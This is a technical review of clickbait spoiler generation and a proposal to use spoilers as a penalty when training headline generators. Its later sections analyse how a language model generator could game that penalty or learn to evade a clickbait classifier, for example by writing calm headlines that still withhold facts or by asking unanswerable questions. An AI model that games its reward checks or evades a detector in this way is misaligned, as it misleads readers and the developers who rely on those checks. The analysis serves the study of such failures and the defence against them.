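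DeBERTa's BLEU-4 was 31 on passage spoilers and about 69 on phrase spoilers (worked out from the combined score for both types). Hagen and colleagues estimated how many spoilers were correct by counting those that scored above cutoffs, which they set to let in few wrong answers. By this count, DeBERTa spoiled 60 to 70% of the phrase posts correctly, and the best models spoiled 35 to 41% of the passage posts correctly. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because many acceptable spoilers score below the cutoffs.

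The models were trained first on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and then on clickbait. In a pilot study with 800 training posts, both stages improved RoBERTa's phrase spoilers. Its BERTScore was 84 with both stages, 70 with only clickbait, 65 with only SQuAD, and 47 with neither.

Predicting the type first turned out not to help. The table gives the estimated number of correct spoilers for DeBERTa on the 826 posts, with a range because the three scores give different estimates:

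| Setup | Correct spoilers |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each type, with the true type given | 411 to 457 |
| One model for both types | 382 to 409 |
| A separate model for each type, with the type predicted | 377 to 392 |

Specialised models write better spoilers than a single model when each gets the right posts, but the classifier sends about one post in five to the wrong model, which cancels the gain. Anyone building a spoiler generator at that time would have done best to skip the classifier, use one model for all posts, and expect about half of the spoilers to be right.

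### SemEval-2023 Task 5

A year later the same group ran a competition on the corpus as part of SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing. According to Fröbe and colleagues, 83 teams registered and 30 took part. The competition had two subtasks, predicting the spoiler type (25 teams) and generating the spoiler (17 teams). Most teams submitted software and never had access to the test posts.

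No team made much progress on classifying spoiler types. The organisers' RoBERTa baseline had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, and only one team beat it, by less than 0.01. That team picked out the paragraphs most relevant to the post and gave only those to a DeBERTa classifier. An entry that used only the post, without the article, still got 0.70. The wording of a post is evidently a strong clue to the type of spoiler it needs. For example, "10 habits of incredibly happy people" can only need a list.

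Teams did better at generating spoilers, and six beat the baseline's BLEU-4 score of 40. The winning team, John King, scored 48. It ran five models, most of them versions of T5, which writes its answer word by word instead of extracting a passage from the article. It then returned the answer that needed the fewest edits to turn it into the other four. If four models answered "washing" or something close to it and one answered "a scented spray", the system would not return "a scented spray".

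Most of the winner's lead came from multipart spoilers, on which it scored 44 and the baseline 12. Extraction models mark one continuous stretch of text, so they need extra steps to collect separate items, such as five foods from five paragraphs, whereas a model that writes can list them directly. The result is more impressive because, as Fröbe and colleagues acknowledge, the scoring favoured extraction, since every reference spoiler was copied from the article.

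The runner-up, Sabrina Spellman, scored highest on passages, with 36. The team made extra training data from Huffington Post articles by cutting out a passage and having the model find the text that fills the gap. No team did best on all three types.

These scores are slightly inflated because the organisers told every generator which type of spoiler to produce. The winning software takes up 45 GB, which makes it awkward to run on every headline a text generator writes during training. Fröbe and colleagues suggest that a first product could spoil only the posts that need a phrase as a spoiler, the type with the best results in both subtasks.

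### Language models since 2024

*Generating clickbait spoilers with an ensemble of large language models* (Woźny and Lango, 2024) uses larger models and three steps. Vicuna, an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters, first rewrites the clickbait as a question. Three fine-tuned versions of Vicuna and the similar LLaMA then each write a spoiler. Finally, a DeBERTa model predicts each spoiler's BLEU score, and the system returns the spoiler with the highest predicted score.

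Rewriting posts as questions helps even an ordinary extraction model. When Woźny and Lango trained DeBERTa on the questions instead of the original posts, its BLEU rose from 32 to 38. Their best system combines this model with the language models, which make different mistakes, and uses a ranking model to choose among the answers. For a post about an agency that might plant a garden on the moon, the ranking model correctly chose DeBERTa's "NASA" over Vicuna's "lunar sunlight". It also chose Vicuna's correct list of the ten habits of happy people, which DeBERTa failed to produce.

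The table compares BLEU scores by type. Every system in it knew the type in advance.

| System | Phrase | Passage | Multipart | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fröbe and colleagues: baseline | 65 | 24 | 12 | 40 |
| Fröbe and colleagues: John King | 66 | 32 | 44 | 48 |
| Fröbe and colleagues: Sabrina Spellman | 64 | 36 | 30 | 47 |
| Woźny and Lango: DeBERTa | 56 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| Woźny and Lango: best combination | 65 | 30 | 29 | 44 |

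Woźny and Lango improved a lot on their own DeBERTa, especially on multipart spoilers. But their best score is below that of the 2023 winner, which they don't include in their comparison. The scores may not be fully comparable, since programs calculate BLEU slightly differently, but the larger models brought no clear improvement on this measure. That may partly reflect a flaw in the measure, and choosing spoilers by their predicted BLEU favours candidates that repeat the article's wording over ones that answer in different words.

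Pal and colleagues tried multitask learning, which trains one model on two related tasks at once. The main task is to find the spoiler using the article's title as the question. For the other, a second model writes a question from the article, and the spoiler generator has to answer that as well. The training loss is

loss = loss on the title + 0.5 × loss on the generated question

On passage spoilers in the test set, BLEU-4 rose by less than one point for each model, from 17.1 to 17.8 for BERT, from 21.8 to 22.6 for a small RoBERTa and from 26.5 to 26.7 for a large one. On phrase spoilers in the validation set, BERT's score fell from 57 to 48.

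The same paper reports a BLEU-4 of 90 on passages and 82 on multipart spoilers for LongT5, a version of T5 for long texts. These figures are hard to believe. A score of 90 means reproducing the annotator's wording almost exactly, and no other system here gets above 36 on passages. The answers may have leaked into the test. The paper's formulas list the reference spoiler among the model's inputs, which is normal in training, but if the test inputs also included it, the model would only have to copy it. Pal and colleagues credit LongT5's ability to process longer texts, which seems unlikely to account for the whole jump because their other models already cover long articles with overlapping windows. Relying on these scores would be unwise until someone else reproduces them.

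By 2026 a developer could skip training a model. For their browser extension, Michaluk and colleagues tried extraction with RoBERTa and fine-tuning a large T5, but had trouble with incoherent output and limited computing power. They settled on GPT-4o-mini, which summarises the page once the reader has opened it. This is convenient, but a summary of the whole page is less specific than the one fact a headline leaves out.

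### Spanish spoilers rated by people

A 2025 Spanish competition at IberLEF, a yearly evaluation campaign for Spanish and related languages, dealt with several of these problems. The competition's organisers included Mordecki and Moncecchi, who define clickbait by the information it withholds. According to IberLEF's *TA1C (Te Ahorré Un Click) Clickbait Detection and Spoiling in Spanish*, systems could answer in their own words, using at most 280 characters.

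One example is a tweet about a Russian model who had called Putin a psychopath and was found dead in a suitcase. The sample spoiler says that her boyfriend killed her out of jealousy and in a dispute over money. In the article, this information is in a long sentence that also includes the former boyfriend's name, his age, his confession and his denial of a political motive. No continuous part of that sentence is as short and clear as the spoiler. But the rewording introduced a small error by calling her ex-boyfriend her boyfriend. Free wording makes spoilers more useful but allows new errors, so someone has to check them against the article.

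The organisers planned to use automatic scores during the competition and then have people rate a sample of the spoilers from 1 to 5 for fluency, conciseness, and accuracy and completeness. González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra (2025), in *Overview of IberLEF 2025*, report that the organisers collected 500 human-written spoilers and that three teams entered the spoiling task. The best team, CogniCIC, prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4 with a few examples and scored 3.88 for accuracy and completeness. In 2023, a team that prompted the open model BLOOM without examples had found it much worse than a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Prompted models had improved a lot by 2025, and human raters don't mark them down for wording that differs from the reference.

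An average of 3.88 is decent, but a fair number of the spoilers could still be bad. The average also combines incomplete spoilers with wrong ones, which would affect a penalty differently. An incomplete spoiler still shows that the headline withheld something, while a wrong one may not.

The Spanish task also allows the answer "No responde" when the article doesn't answer the question. One tweet asks whether coronavirus vaccination will be compulsory, but the article says only that Peru's president hadn't addressed the matter. A model trained on the Webis corpus would still have to give some words from the article as the spoiler.

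## Using a spoiler generator to penalise withheld information

The headline "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella" leaves out the product's name. A spoiler generator can find the name, and the developer can then subtract a penalty for the omission from the text generator's reward.

Nobody appears to have published a headline generator trained this way. The decoding penalty of Aperstein and colleagues comes closest, but its classifier takes only the headline as input. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested separately but not together.

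### From a headline to a penalty

Once the generator has written a headline, scoring it takes three steps:

1. A language model turns the headline into the question it raises, as Woźny and Lango did with a one-line prompt.
2. The spoiler generator answers the question from the article and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A question answering model sees the question and the headline, but not the article. The probability that it gives the same answer is called "stated" below.

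The penalty is high only if the spoiler is confident, short and missing from the headline:

penalty = confidence × brevity × (1 − stated)

Brevity can be set to 1 for spoilers of up to five words and to 5 divided by the word count for longer ones. A typical passage spoiler, at 24 words, then has a brevity of 0.21. The five-word limit is arbitrary, but some limit makes sense because a headline has room for a name, not a paragraph.

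Here is the calculation for two headlines about the peanut butter recall, with invented probabilities:

| | Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella | Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which spread did the company recall? | What did Tilbrook recall? |
| Spoiler | Tilbrook's crunchy peanut butter | crunchy peanut butter |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
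| Brevity | 1 | 1 |
| Stated | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Penalty | 0.90 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.90 × 1 × 0.03 = 0.03 |

In the earlier example, the withholding headline had a click rate of 1.5% and the informative one 1.0%. With the classifier's scores, λ had to be about 3.3 for the informative headline to score higher. With the spoiler penalty, λ only has to be above 0.5 / 0.83 ≈ 0.6. If "You won't BELIEVE which popular spread could poison your family" gets the same penalty of 0.86 as the withholding headline, a λ of 1 is enough for the informative headline to outscore it too. The penalty doesn't measure loud wording, so a publisher that dislikes such wording would also have to subtract a classifier's score.

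### Question-answering rewards for summaries

Using a question answering model to reward a text generator is the best-tested part of this procedure. Researchers tried it on news summaries in 2018 and 2019, reasoning that a good summary lets people answer questions about an article they haven't read.

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a model to build summaries of about 60 words from pieces of the article. Their earlier version, *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018), used the same idea on shorter texts. They made up to ten questions per article by blanking out words in a human-written summary. The main part of the reward was

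average of log P(correct answer, given the generated summary and the question)

Other parts rewarded overlap with the human summary, unbroken stretches of text and a suitable length.

On CNN articles, this training with questions about names raised the ROUGE-1 score, which measures the share of words in common with human summaries, from 16.4 to 27.4. Some of that gain must come from the part of the reward that directly measured word overlap. Copying the first three sentences of the article scored 28.8. In a more informative test with people, workers who saw the article with the trained model's summary in bold answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for summaries from the model without the reward and 87.3% for workers who got human summaries. Each kind of summary was tested on a different set of only about 20 articles, so easier articles could explain part of the difference.

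Some questions were nearly useless as a reward. When the blank was a sentence's main word, often a verb, the question answering model got 34.9% right with no text and 35.7% with the full article. When the blank was a name, it got 15.8% right with no text and 46.3% with the article. A headline penalty should therefore work best when the missing fact is a name.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made questions by blanking out names in the article itself. This matters for headlines, because a newsroom has no ideal headline to take questions from. Their reward combined word overlap with two measures of how well a BERT model could answer from the summary, and they mixed it equally with imitation of human summaries. Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

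| Summaries | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Reward for word overlap alone | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Reward with question answering | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| The same, plus articles without human summaries | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Written by people | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Rewarding word overlap raised the overlap score but made the text much worse. The question-answering reward improved relevance with little loss of readability, although training on articles without human summaries made the text somewhat harder to read.

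More recent systems use similar rewards for notes that a model keeps for later use. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model summarises a person's past answers, and its reward depends on how accurately a second model can predict other answers from the summary. *AWM* (2026) rewards an agent for answering a question about a long document, and gives a correct answer more credit if the agent's notes still contain the information needed. A correct answer with poor notes still ranks above a wrong answer with good ones. A developer could similarly rank every headline that states the fact above every one that doesn't, and use clicks only to order them within each group. This would make λ unnecessary, but misjudging whether a headline states the fact would outweigh any difference in clicks.

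Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, offer a way to deal with lucky guesses. They reward notes for how much they improve a model's prediction of the answer over its prediction without them:

reward = log P(answer, given the notes) − log P(answer)

Headlines need a similar correction. A language model may already know that Google is the second most powerful brand, and would then answer correctly from a headline that withholds the name. The developer can replace (1 − stated) in the penalty with

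(1 − probability with the headline) / (1 − probability with the question alone)

If the model gives "Google" a probability of 0.8 with or without the headline, the factor is 1, so the fact counts as missing. Without the correction, the factor would be only 0.2.

This work shows that question answering can work as a reward, but it is harder to use for headlines because each headline in the procedure above determines its own question. Arumae and Liu chose their questions before the model wrote a summary, as did Scialom and colleagues. A headline generator can instead lower the penalty by raising a different question rather than answering the original one.

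### Plain headlines and unanswerable questions

The main technical obstacle is that the 2022 spoiler models always return a spoiler. Hagen and colleagues assumed that a perfect detector had already picked out the clickbait. They also pretrained their models on the first version of SQuAD rather than the second, which adds unanswerable questions, because they didn't expect clickbait to be "unspoilable". These choices were reasonable for a tool used only on clickbait, but a penalty has to score every headline the generator writes, including good ones.

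Suppose the model treats "Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella" as clickbait and returns "jars sold before March" with a confidence of 0.7. The spoiler is short and the headline doesn't contain it, so the penalty is about 0.69. The headline that withholds information gets a penalty of 0.86, only 0.17 more, so λ has to be about 3 before the informative headline scores higher, which is almost as bad as with the classifier.

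Running a clickbait classifier first and generating spoilers only for the headlines it flags would protect the good headline from a penalty, but the calm headline that withholds information would escape one too. It would be better to train the spoiler generator to output a spoiler, "nothing withheld" or "unanswered". The last two need separate labels because a headline that raises a question the article never answers deserves a penalty, while a complete headline doesn't.

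Most of the training data could come from the existing corpora:

| Headline | Article | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait post from the 2022 Webis corpus | Original | Its spoiler |
| The same post, rewritten to include its spoiler | Original | Nothing withheld |
| The same post | Original with the answer cut out | Unanswered |
| Ordinary tweet from the 2017 Webis corpus | Original | Nothing withheld |

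Before this stage, the developer can pretrain the model on SQuAD 2.0 to teach it that some questions have no answer.

Hagen and colleagues suggest paraphrasing clickbait posts to include their spoilers, although they didn't try it. For the workout tweet, the result could be "Washing your workout clothes keeps them from stinking". The original and the paraphrase share an article, so the model can't tell them apart by topic. Cutting the answers out of the articles is fairly easy because the corpus marks their positions, and all the phrase spoilers and 98% of the passage spoilers each come from a single passage. A program would still have to look for places where the article repeats the answer.

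A person needs to check the ordinary tweets, since raters sometimes gave a zero to calm tweets that withheld information. These tweets are worth checking because they are real headlines, and a model trained only on rewrites might learn to recognise the rewriter's style. The developer should then test the model on plain headlines from other publishers and count how often it returns an unnecessary spoiler.

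If the improved model gives the informative Tilbrook headline only a 5% chance of needing a spoiler, the headline's penalty drops from 0.69 to about 0.05, even if "jars sold before March" is still the best candidate. The required λ falls back to about 0.6.

A spoiler generator used as a penalty should handle uncertain cases differently from one used as a tool for readers. Hagen and colleagues advise that a public tool should return no spoiler when in doubt, to avoid misinformation. In a penalty, a missing spoiler would subtract nothing from the reward, so training would favour headlines for which the generator's output is uncertain. The developer could send doubtful cases to a stronger model or give them an average penalty.

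### Lowering the penalty without informing the reader

Even an accurate spoiler generator leaves a headline several ways to get a low penalty while telling the reader little.

**Asking what the article never answers.** "Will Tilbrook survive the salmonella scare?" has no spoiler if the article doesn't discuss the company's future. Confidence is then close to zero, and so is the penalty, although this is arguably the worst kind of clickbait because even clicking doesn't help. The check is to add the probability of the "unanswered" outcome:

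penalty = confidence × brevity × (1 − stated) + unanswered

With a confidence of 0.1 and an "unanswered" probability of 0.8, the penalty rises from at most 0.1 to at least 0.8. Some unanswered questions are harmless, though. Mordecki and colleagues don't count a tweet that asks where readers were when a cyclist won an Olympic medal in Sydney, since nobody would expect the article to contain the answer. The training data should include such cases under "nothing withheld".

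Training could push a generator toward list headlines, whose answers are spread over many passages. "Five things to check in your kitchen after the salmonella recall", for example, needs a list as its spoiler. The average multipart spoiler has 34 words, which gives a brevity of 0.15, and extraction models rarely find all the parts. A developer can check for this shift by tracking the share of list headlines and the average spoiler length during training. If both rise, the penalty should use a spoiler generator that writes its answers instead of extracting them, and it should measure brevity per item. Five items in 34 words average about seven words each, for a brevity of 0.74. A headline that names one of the five would then count as stating a fifth of the answer.

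A headline can avoid the penalty by stating a trivial fact. If the first step turns "Popular spread with a blue lid recalled over salmonella" into "What colour is the lid?", the headline contains the answer and gets no penalty, even though it doesn't name the product. To prevent this, the developer can take a few questions from the article before the generator writes anything, as Scialom and colleagues did, and check whether the headline answers the most important one. The article's questions shouldn't entirely replace the headline's own question. If they did, "Salmonella recall costs Tilbrook £2 million" would get a penalty for not naming the product, although it withholds nothing from investors.

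A headline can also close the curiosity gap with a false answer. *Learning to Identify Ambiguous and Misleading News Headlines* (2017) treats headlines that omit key information and headlines that contradict the story as separate problems. A penalty should do the same. If a headline falsely says that Tilbrook recalled its smooth peanut butter, the spoiler generator may detect nothing missing. Jeong and colleagues warn of the same failure in their notes, where a model can earn the reward by making up plausible text, and they add a second reward for staying close to the source. For headlines, a faithfulness check like the one in *HonestBait* would serve a similar purpose.

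### Every headline leaves something out

An obvious objection is that a 12-word headline has to omit nearly everything in a 600-word article. If omission makes a headline clickbait, then every headline is clickbait, and the penalty may favour long headlines crammed with details.

The labelling rules of Mordecki and colleagues deal with this by exempting omissions that are obvious from context. "New York Governor Andrew Cuomo resigns amid the sexual harassment scandal" isn't clickbait because readers already knew which scandal it meant, but a headline about a Trump family scandal overshadowing the Republican convention is, because readers didn't know which one. A football club that reports 17 coronavirus cases needn't list the players, because the number of cases is the main news. Their labellers agreed well, so the distinction isn't arbitrary, but the spoiler generator would need the publication's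 name and date to apply it.

In *Which questions should I answer?* (2024), Wu, Mangla and colleagues trained a model to score the importance of questions, using 1,766 that linguists had rated by how much an answer would help someone understand the text. Articles were more likely to answer the questions that scored high. Ordinary readers made similar distinctions in *Inquisitive Question Generation for High Level Text Comprehension* (2020), where workers rated readers' questions from 1 to 5 by whether the rest of the article should answer them. The average was 3.18, and only 29% scored 4 or more.

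The penalty can therefore get another factor:

penalty = importance × confidence × brevity × (1 − stated) + unanswered

If the product's name has an importance of 0.9 and the date of sale 0.2, omitting the name adds more than four times as much to the penalty as omitting the date, other things being equal. The importance score must reflect how much a fact matters to the story, not to the world. Most clickbait withholds something trivial, so a penalty that left out trivial facts would miss most clickbait. The answer "washing" matters little in general, but it's the whole point of the article about workout clothes. The measure used by Wu and colleagues fits this well because it is based on what would help someone understand that particular text.

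The brevity factor is more contentious. Mordecki and colleagues count "Africa eradicates polio: How it achieved this historic milestone" as clickbait, although the article answers the question well and at length. Because the answer is long, the factor would give this headline almost no penalty. That seems right if the aim is to get short facts into headlines, since no headline could explain how a continent eradicated polio. A publisher that wants to discourage every deliberate curiosity gap would have to drop the factor and accept fewer "how" headlines.

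### Cost per headline

A classifier that reads only the headline takes little compute. Michaluk and colleagues trained theirs on a workstation without a graphics card, except for the part that OpenAI's model handles. They call their browser extension cost-effective but publish no prices or timings.

A spoiler generator has to read the article as well as the headline. Articles in the 2022 Webis corpus average about 610 words and posts about 12, so a spoiler generator processes roughly 50 times as much text as a classifier. Woźny and Lango's three language models are also much larger, with 13 billion parameters each, more than 100 times as many as a standard BERT classifier. By a rough estimate, running all three on an article takes over 10,000 times as much computation as running BERT on its headline. That excludes the computation needed to turn the headline into a question and check whether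 the headline states the answer.

Choosing the questions in advance avoids most of this computation. If the text generator writes 16 headlines for each article, a spoiler generator that starts from the headline has to read the article 16 times. If the questions come from the article instead, the model reads it once and stores the answers, and each headline needs only a short check of whether it states them. The developer would still want to run the full procedure on a random sample of headlines, because a headline may raise a question that wasn't chosen in advance.

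Preference optimisation needs only one score per training headline, so even the full procedure may be feasible. For 32,000 headlines of 12 words, each with a 610-word article, the spoiler generator would process about 20 million words.

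## Whether generators get past the classifier and keep the curiosity gap

Clickbait can get past a penalising classifier in three ways:

- The click-trained generator proposes more clickbait, so more of it passes even if the classifier misses the same share as before.
- The developer publishes the passing headline with the highest click score, which is often clickbait that the classifier missed.
- Training makes the generator write more of the kinds of clickbait that the classifier misses.

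Only the last of these is learned evasion, because the other two would happen even if the generator had never trained against the classifier. So a newsroom that finds clickbait on its site can't conclude that the generator has learned to evade the penalty.

### More clickbait among the candidates

Zingel, the detector that won the 2017 competition, caught 65% of the clickbait and missed 35%. Its precision of 0.719 implies that it also flagged about 8% of the ordinary tweets. Suppose a developer uses a classifier with these error rates to discard every headline it flags. Here is what happens to 1,000 candidates if 24% of them are clickbait, as in the competition, and if 80% are:

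| | 24% clickbait | 80% clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait candidates | 240 | 800 |
| Clickbait that passes | 84 | 280 |
| Ordinary candidates | 760 | 200 |
| Ordinary headlines that pass | 699 | 184 |
| Clickbait as a share of all that pass | 11% | 60% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, and no generator has learned anything about it. The general rule is

odds of clickbait after filtering = odds before × (share of clickbait missed / share of ordinary headlines passed)

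For zingel, the fraction is 0.35 / 0.92 = 0.38. If 24% of the headlines are clickbait, filtering lowers the odds of clickbait from 0.32 to 0.12. If 80% are, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5. The filter always cuts the odds by the same factor, so more clickbait in the input means more in the output. A more accurate classifier helps, but not enough. With the error rates of the 2026 hybrid detector (10.4% of clickbait missed, 7.5% of ordinary headlines flagged), clickbait would make up about 3% of the passing headlines when the input is 24% clickbait, and 31% when it is 80%.

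The 80% is an assumption, and the real error rates would differ from Zingel's, which were measured on tweets that people wrote. Clickbait from a generator that overuses the word "shocking" is probably easier to catch than the average clickbait tweet, in which case the classifier would miss less than 35% of it.

### Picking the headline with the most clicks

Publishers don't choose at random among the headlines that pass the classifier. Suppose the generator writes ten candidates per article, each with a 24% chance of being clickbait and an 8.4% chance of being clickbait that the classifier misses. If the misses are independent, at least one clickbait headline passes for 58% of articles. If clickbait also always gets a higher click score than ordinary headlines, a newsroom that publishes the passing headline with the highest score publishes clickbait for 58% of its articles, compared with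 11% if it chose randomly. When 80% of the candidates are clickbait, choosing by score leads it to publish clickbait for 96% of its articles.

These are upper limits, because clickbait doesn't always win and a classifier's misses on the same article tend to be correlated. If it misses one calmly worded clickbait headline about a recall, it will probably miss the next.

Click predictors also make mistakes. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) tested several language models on Upworthy's headline experiments. The best one, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, identified the headline with the highest click rate in 46.9% of tests, which they call only marginally better than random. A similar model was right 86.5% of the time on the easier task of choosing between two headlines with a clear winner. A newsroom that relies on such a predictor will often miss the headline that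 readers would have clicked most. These misses reduce published clickbait only if the predictor's errors don't favour clickbait, and a predictor trained on Upworthy's clicks may well overrate Upworthy's style.

### Learning which clickbait passes

Training a generator against the classifier can raise the classifier's miss rate. Suppose 70% of a generator's clickbait is loud, and the classifier misses a fifth of it. The other 30% withholds facts in calm language, and the classifier misses 70% of that. The overall miss rate is then 35%. Now suppose training with the penalty changes the mix to 10% loud and 90% calm. The same classifier now misses 65% of the clickbait.

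If 80% of the candidates are clickbait both before and after this training, the number of flagged headlines per 1,000 drops from 536 to 296. To a developer tracking that number, this would look like great progress, although the generator writes as much clickbait as before. If independent raters still call the calm headlines clickbait, the number dropped because the generator learned to evade the classifier.

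The table combines the three effects. Its last column assumes, as before, that clickbait always gets the higher click score.

| Clickbait among candidates | Clickbait the classifier misses | Published clickbait, random choice | Published clickbait, best of ten by clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 35% | 11% | 58% |
| 24% | 65% | 18% | 82% |
| 80% | 35% | 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 65% | 74% | over 99% |

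With a classifier as weak as zingel, the number of clickbait candidates matters far more than learned evasion. Even if 24% of a generator's headlines were clickbait and it learned to get all the clickbait past the classifier, clickbait would make up only 26% of the passing headlines. Learned evasion has a larger effect when the classifier is good. With the hybrid detector's error rates, it could raise the clickbait share of passing headlines from about 3% to about 25%.

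How easily a generator learns this depends on whether the classifier's cues attract clicks. Some cues, such as questions, seem to reduce clicks. No question got past all four of the detectors that Molina and colleagues compared. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) estimated the effect of questions on clicks from 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The question headlines had a click rate 0.12 percentage points lower on average (standard error 0.02), which is sizeable given that Upworthy's headline tests had an overall click rate of about 1.3%. The estimate covers everything that tends to differ between a question and a statement, so the question mark alone may not explain the difference.

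The click score and the penalty would therefore both push a generator away from questions. It could replace "Which of its spreads has Tilbrook recalled over salmonella?" with "Tilbrook recalls one of its spreads over salmonella". The clickbait score would fall and clicks would probably rise, but the reader still wouldn't know which spread was recalled.

Click data can also reward headlines for withholding information, even when they contain no sensational words. Ye and colleagues report an Upworthy test of two headlines for the same article. The first states the finding: "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay". The second offers people who know someone afraid of gay people "A Cartoon That Will Ease Them Back To Reality". The first got 41 clicks from 4,080 impressions (1.0%), and the second got 120 from 4,155 (2.9%). The two also address different readers,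 so withholding may not fully explain the difference. But a generator tuned on this pair learns to produce headlines that leave out the finding, and a penalty on words like "shocking" wouldn't prevent that.

Language models trained against other kinds of detector have learned to get past them. No study of headline generators cited here tests directly for this. A direct test would require training the same generator with and without the penalty and having independent judges rate the headlines that the classifier passes. The available evidence comes from experiments on click training, a few published headlines and the behaviour of human publishers.

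### Click training at Yale

The most relevant experiment is in *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025), a working paper later retitled *From What Works to Why It Works*. Sudhir's talk is based on this study, which uses 23,437 headlines from Upworthy's A/B tests. Standard tuning on the test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the language more hyperbolic and the vocabulary narrower. According to Sudhir, the tuned model overused the five words it used most and lost many rarer ones.

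If every headline containing "shocking" counts as clickbait, at least 43.7% of this generator's output was clickbait. A share of 80% is therefore plausible for a generator trained heavily for clicks, although such blatant clickbait is the easiest to detect.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model why headlines win as well as which ones won. They do this in four steps:

1. A reasoning model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes explanations for the wins.
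2. They keep an explanation only if it improves the generated headlines across the whole training set.
3. A search program finds the best combination of the remaining explanations.
4. The model gets these explanations as text during preference optimisation.

As they put it, the β in the preference loss limits how far the model moves from the original, while the explanations limit where it moves. Human evaluators preferred the guided model's headlines 38% of the time and the standard tuned model's 31.5% of the time, and the remaining 30.5% were presumably ties. When evaluators picked a side, they chose the guided model about 55% of the time. This lead is small, though Sudhir's slides describe it as winning "handily", and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators' preferences also may not match what readers click.

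The guided model used less clickbait and hyperbole than the standard one and kept a wider vocabulary, even though Wang and colleagues didn't target any of these directly. Its advantage was greatest when there was little training data.

They also tried penalising clickbait directly, which is the test most relevant to a classifier penalty. The penalty did not improve all of their measures at once, and neither did the other alternatives, which included advice from human experts and four existing methods for generating hypotheses.

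This result is evidence that a penalty is hard to get right, but not that the generator evaded it. A penalty would fail the test if it cut clickbait sharply but reduced engagement somewhat, which is the ordinary trade-off that λ controls. It would also fail if it removed "shocking" but left the vocabulary narrow. Wang and colleagues don't say in their abstract how they built the penalty, how strong it was or which measures it failed to improve.

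The guided model's lower clickbait scores need the same caution. The explanations that Wang and colleagues mention include the curiosity gap, telling the story through a protagonist, and including details that matter to the audience. A model that follows all this advice could write "Tilbrook recalls a spread that thousands of parents put in school lunches". The headline names the company, contains a detail that parents care about and has no sensational words, but it withholds the product. Sudhir measured clickbait in the standard model by counting phrases, and this headline would score zero on such a count. Measured clickbait can therefore fall while the training encourages the curiosity gap.

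*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* uses prompts that can combine the "curiosity" strategy with a "tailored" level of detail, which means including names and concrete details from the article. A generator given both instructions has to write a specific, faithful headline that still leaves something out.

### Upworthy's faulty tests

Neither Wang and colleagues' abstract nor Sudhir's slides mention leaving out the Upworthy tests with suspect randomisation. The slides give the size of the whole archive, 32,487 tests. Wang and colleagues' study used 23,437 headlines, less than a third of the 77,245 that Ye and colleagues found in tests of headlines alone. Wang and colleagues must therefore have filtered the data, but the filter may have been unrelated to the randomisation problem.

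According to Matias, the problem probably came from Cloudflare, an outside service that Upworthy used to store copies of its pages and cope with bursts of traffic. From June 2013, Cloudflare seems to have stored only one version of a page at a time and shown it to everyone until the copy expired and another version replaced it. The headline visitors saw then depended on when they arrived instead of on chance. A headline might have won because it was shown in the evening, when people may have had more time to click.

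The Upworthy Research Archive's maintainers now mark the suspect tests in a separate column. They discourage researchers from using tests from that period to confirm hypotheses, according to the *about the archive* page. The tests are easy to exclude, and Persson and colleagues did so before analyzing question headlines.

The fault probably matters little to the Yale study's main finding, because people can count the jump in "shocking" in the tuned model's output whether or not the training data were sound. Both tuned models also presumably learned from the same tests. The fault matters more for the explanations, because a claim such as "curiosity gaps win clicks" depends on the tests being fair. But the findings that held up in the re-analyses Matias describes include those of two large studies of headline wording, one on 24,333 pairs of headlines and the other on 22,743 tests. A model tuned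 on the same archive is unlikely to be much more sensitive to the fault than those studies, although nobody seems to have checked.

### Five headlines written under a penalty

Aperstein and colleagues publish headlines from a generator with a clickbait penalty. Their penalty works during decoding, so the generator can't learn to evade it, but the examples can still show what gets past it. For each of five news stories, they give the original neutral headline, a rewrite without the penalty and a rewrite with it. A second model steered both rewrites toward a particular tactic, which was a curiosity gap for three of the five stories.

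They describe the headlines with the penalty as "more restrained and informative". The table compares what happened to the facts in the neutral headlines:

| Fact in the neutral headline | Rewrite without the penalty | Rewrite with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Kane broke a personal record and Dortmund lost | Mentions a "remarkable milestone" and the defeat | Mentions neither |
| Venezuela's crisis has led to a gambling boom | "Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets" | "Frenzied Quest for Luck" |
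| A US tax bill has slowed plans for Arctic drilling | "Fiscal legislation", but no drilling | "Fiscal freeze", and no drilling |
| The Apple case reveals a government rift over encryption policy | "Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy" | "Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets" |
| Lockheed Martin won a $450 million Pentagon contract | Gives the amount | Calls the deal "lucrative" and leaves out the amount |

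The headlines with the penalty mostly contain fewer facts than those without it. The Lockheed pair is the clearest. Without the penalty, the headline asks what is behind the Pentagon's $450 million investment. With it, the headline is "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The cost to taxpayers is presumably $450 million, the very number that the rewrite dropped. ("Deal" is at least more accurate than "investment".)

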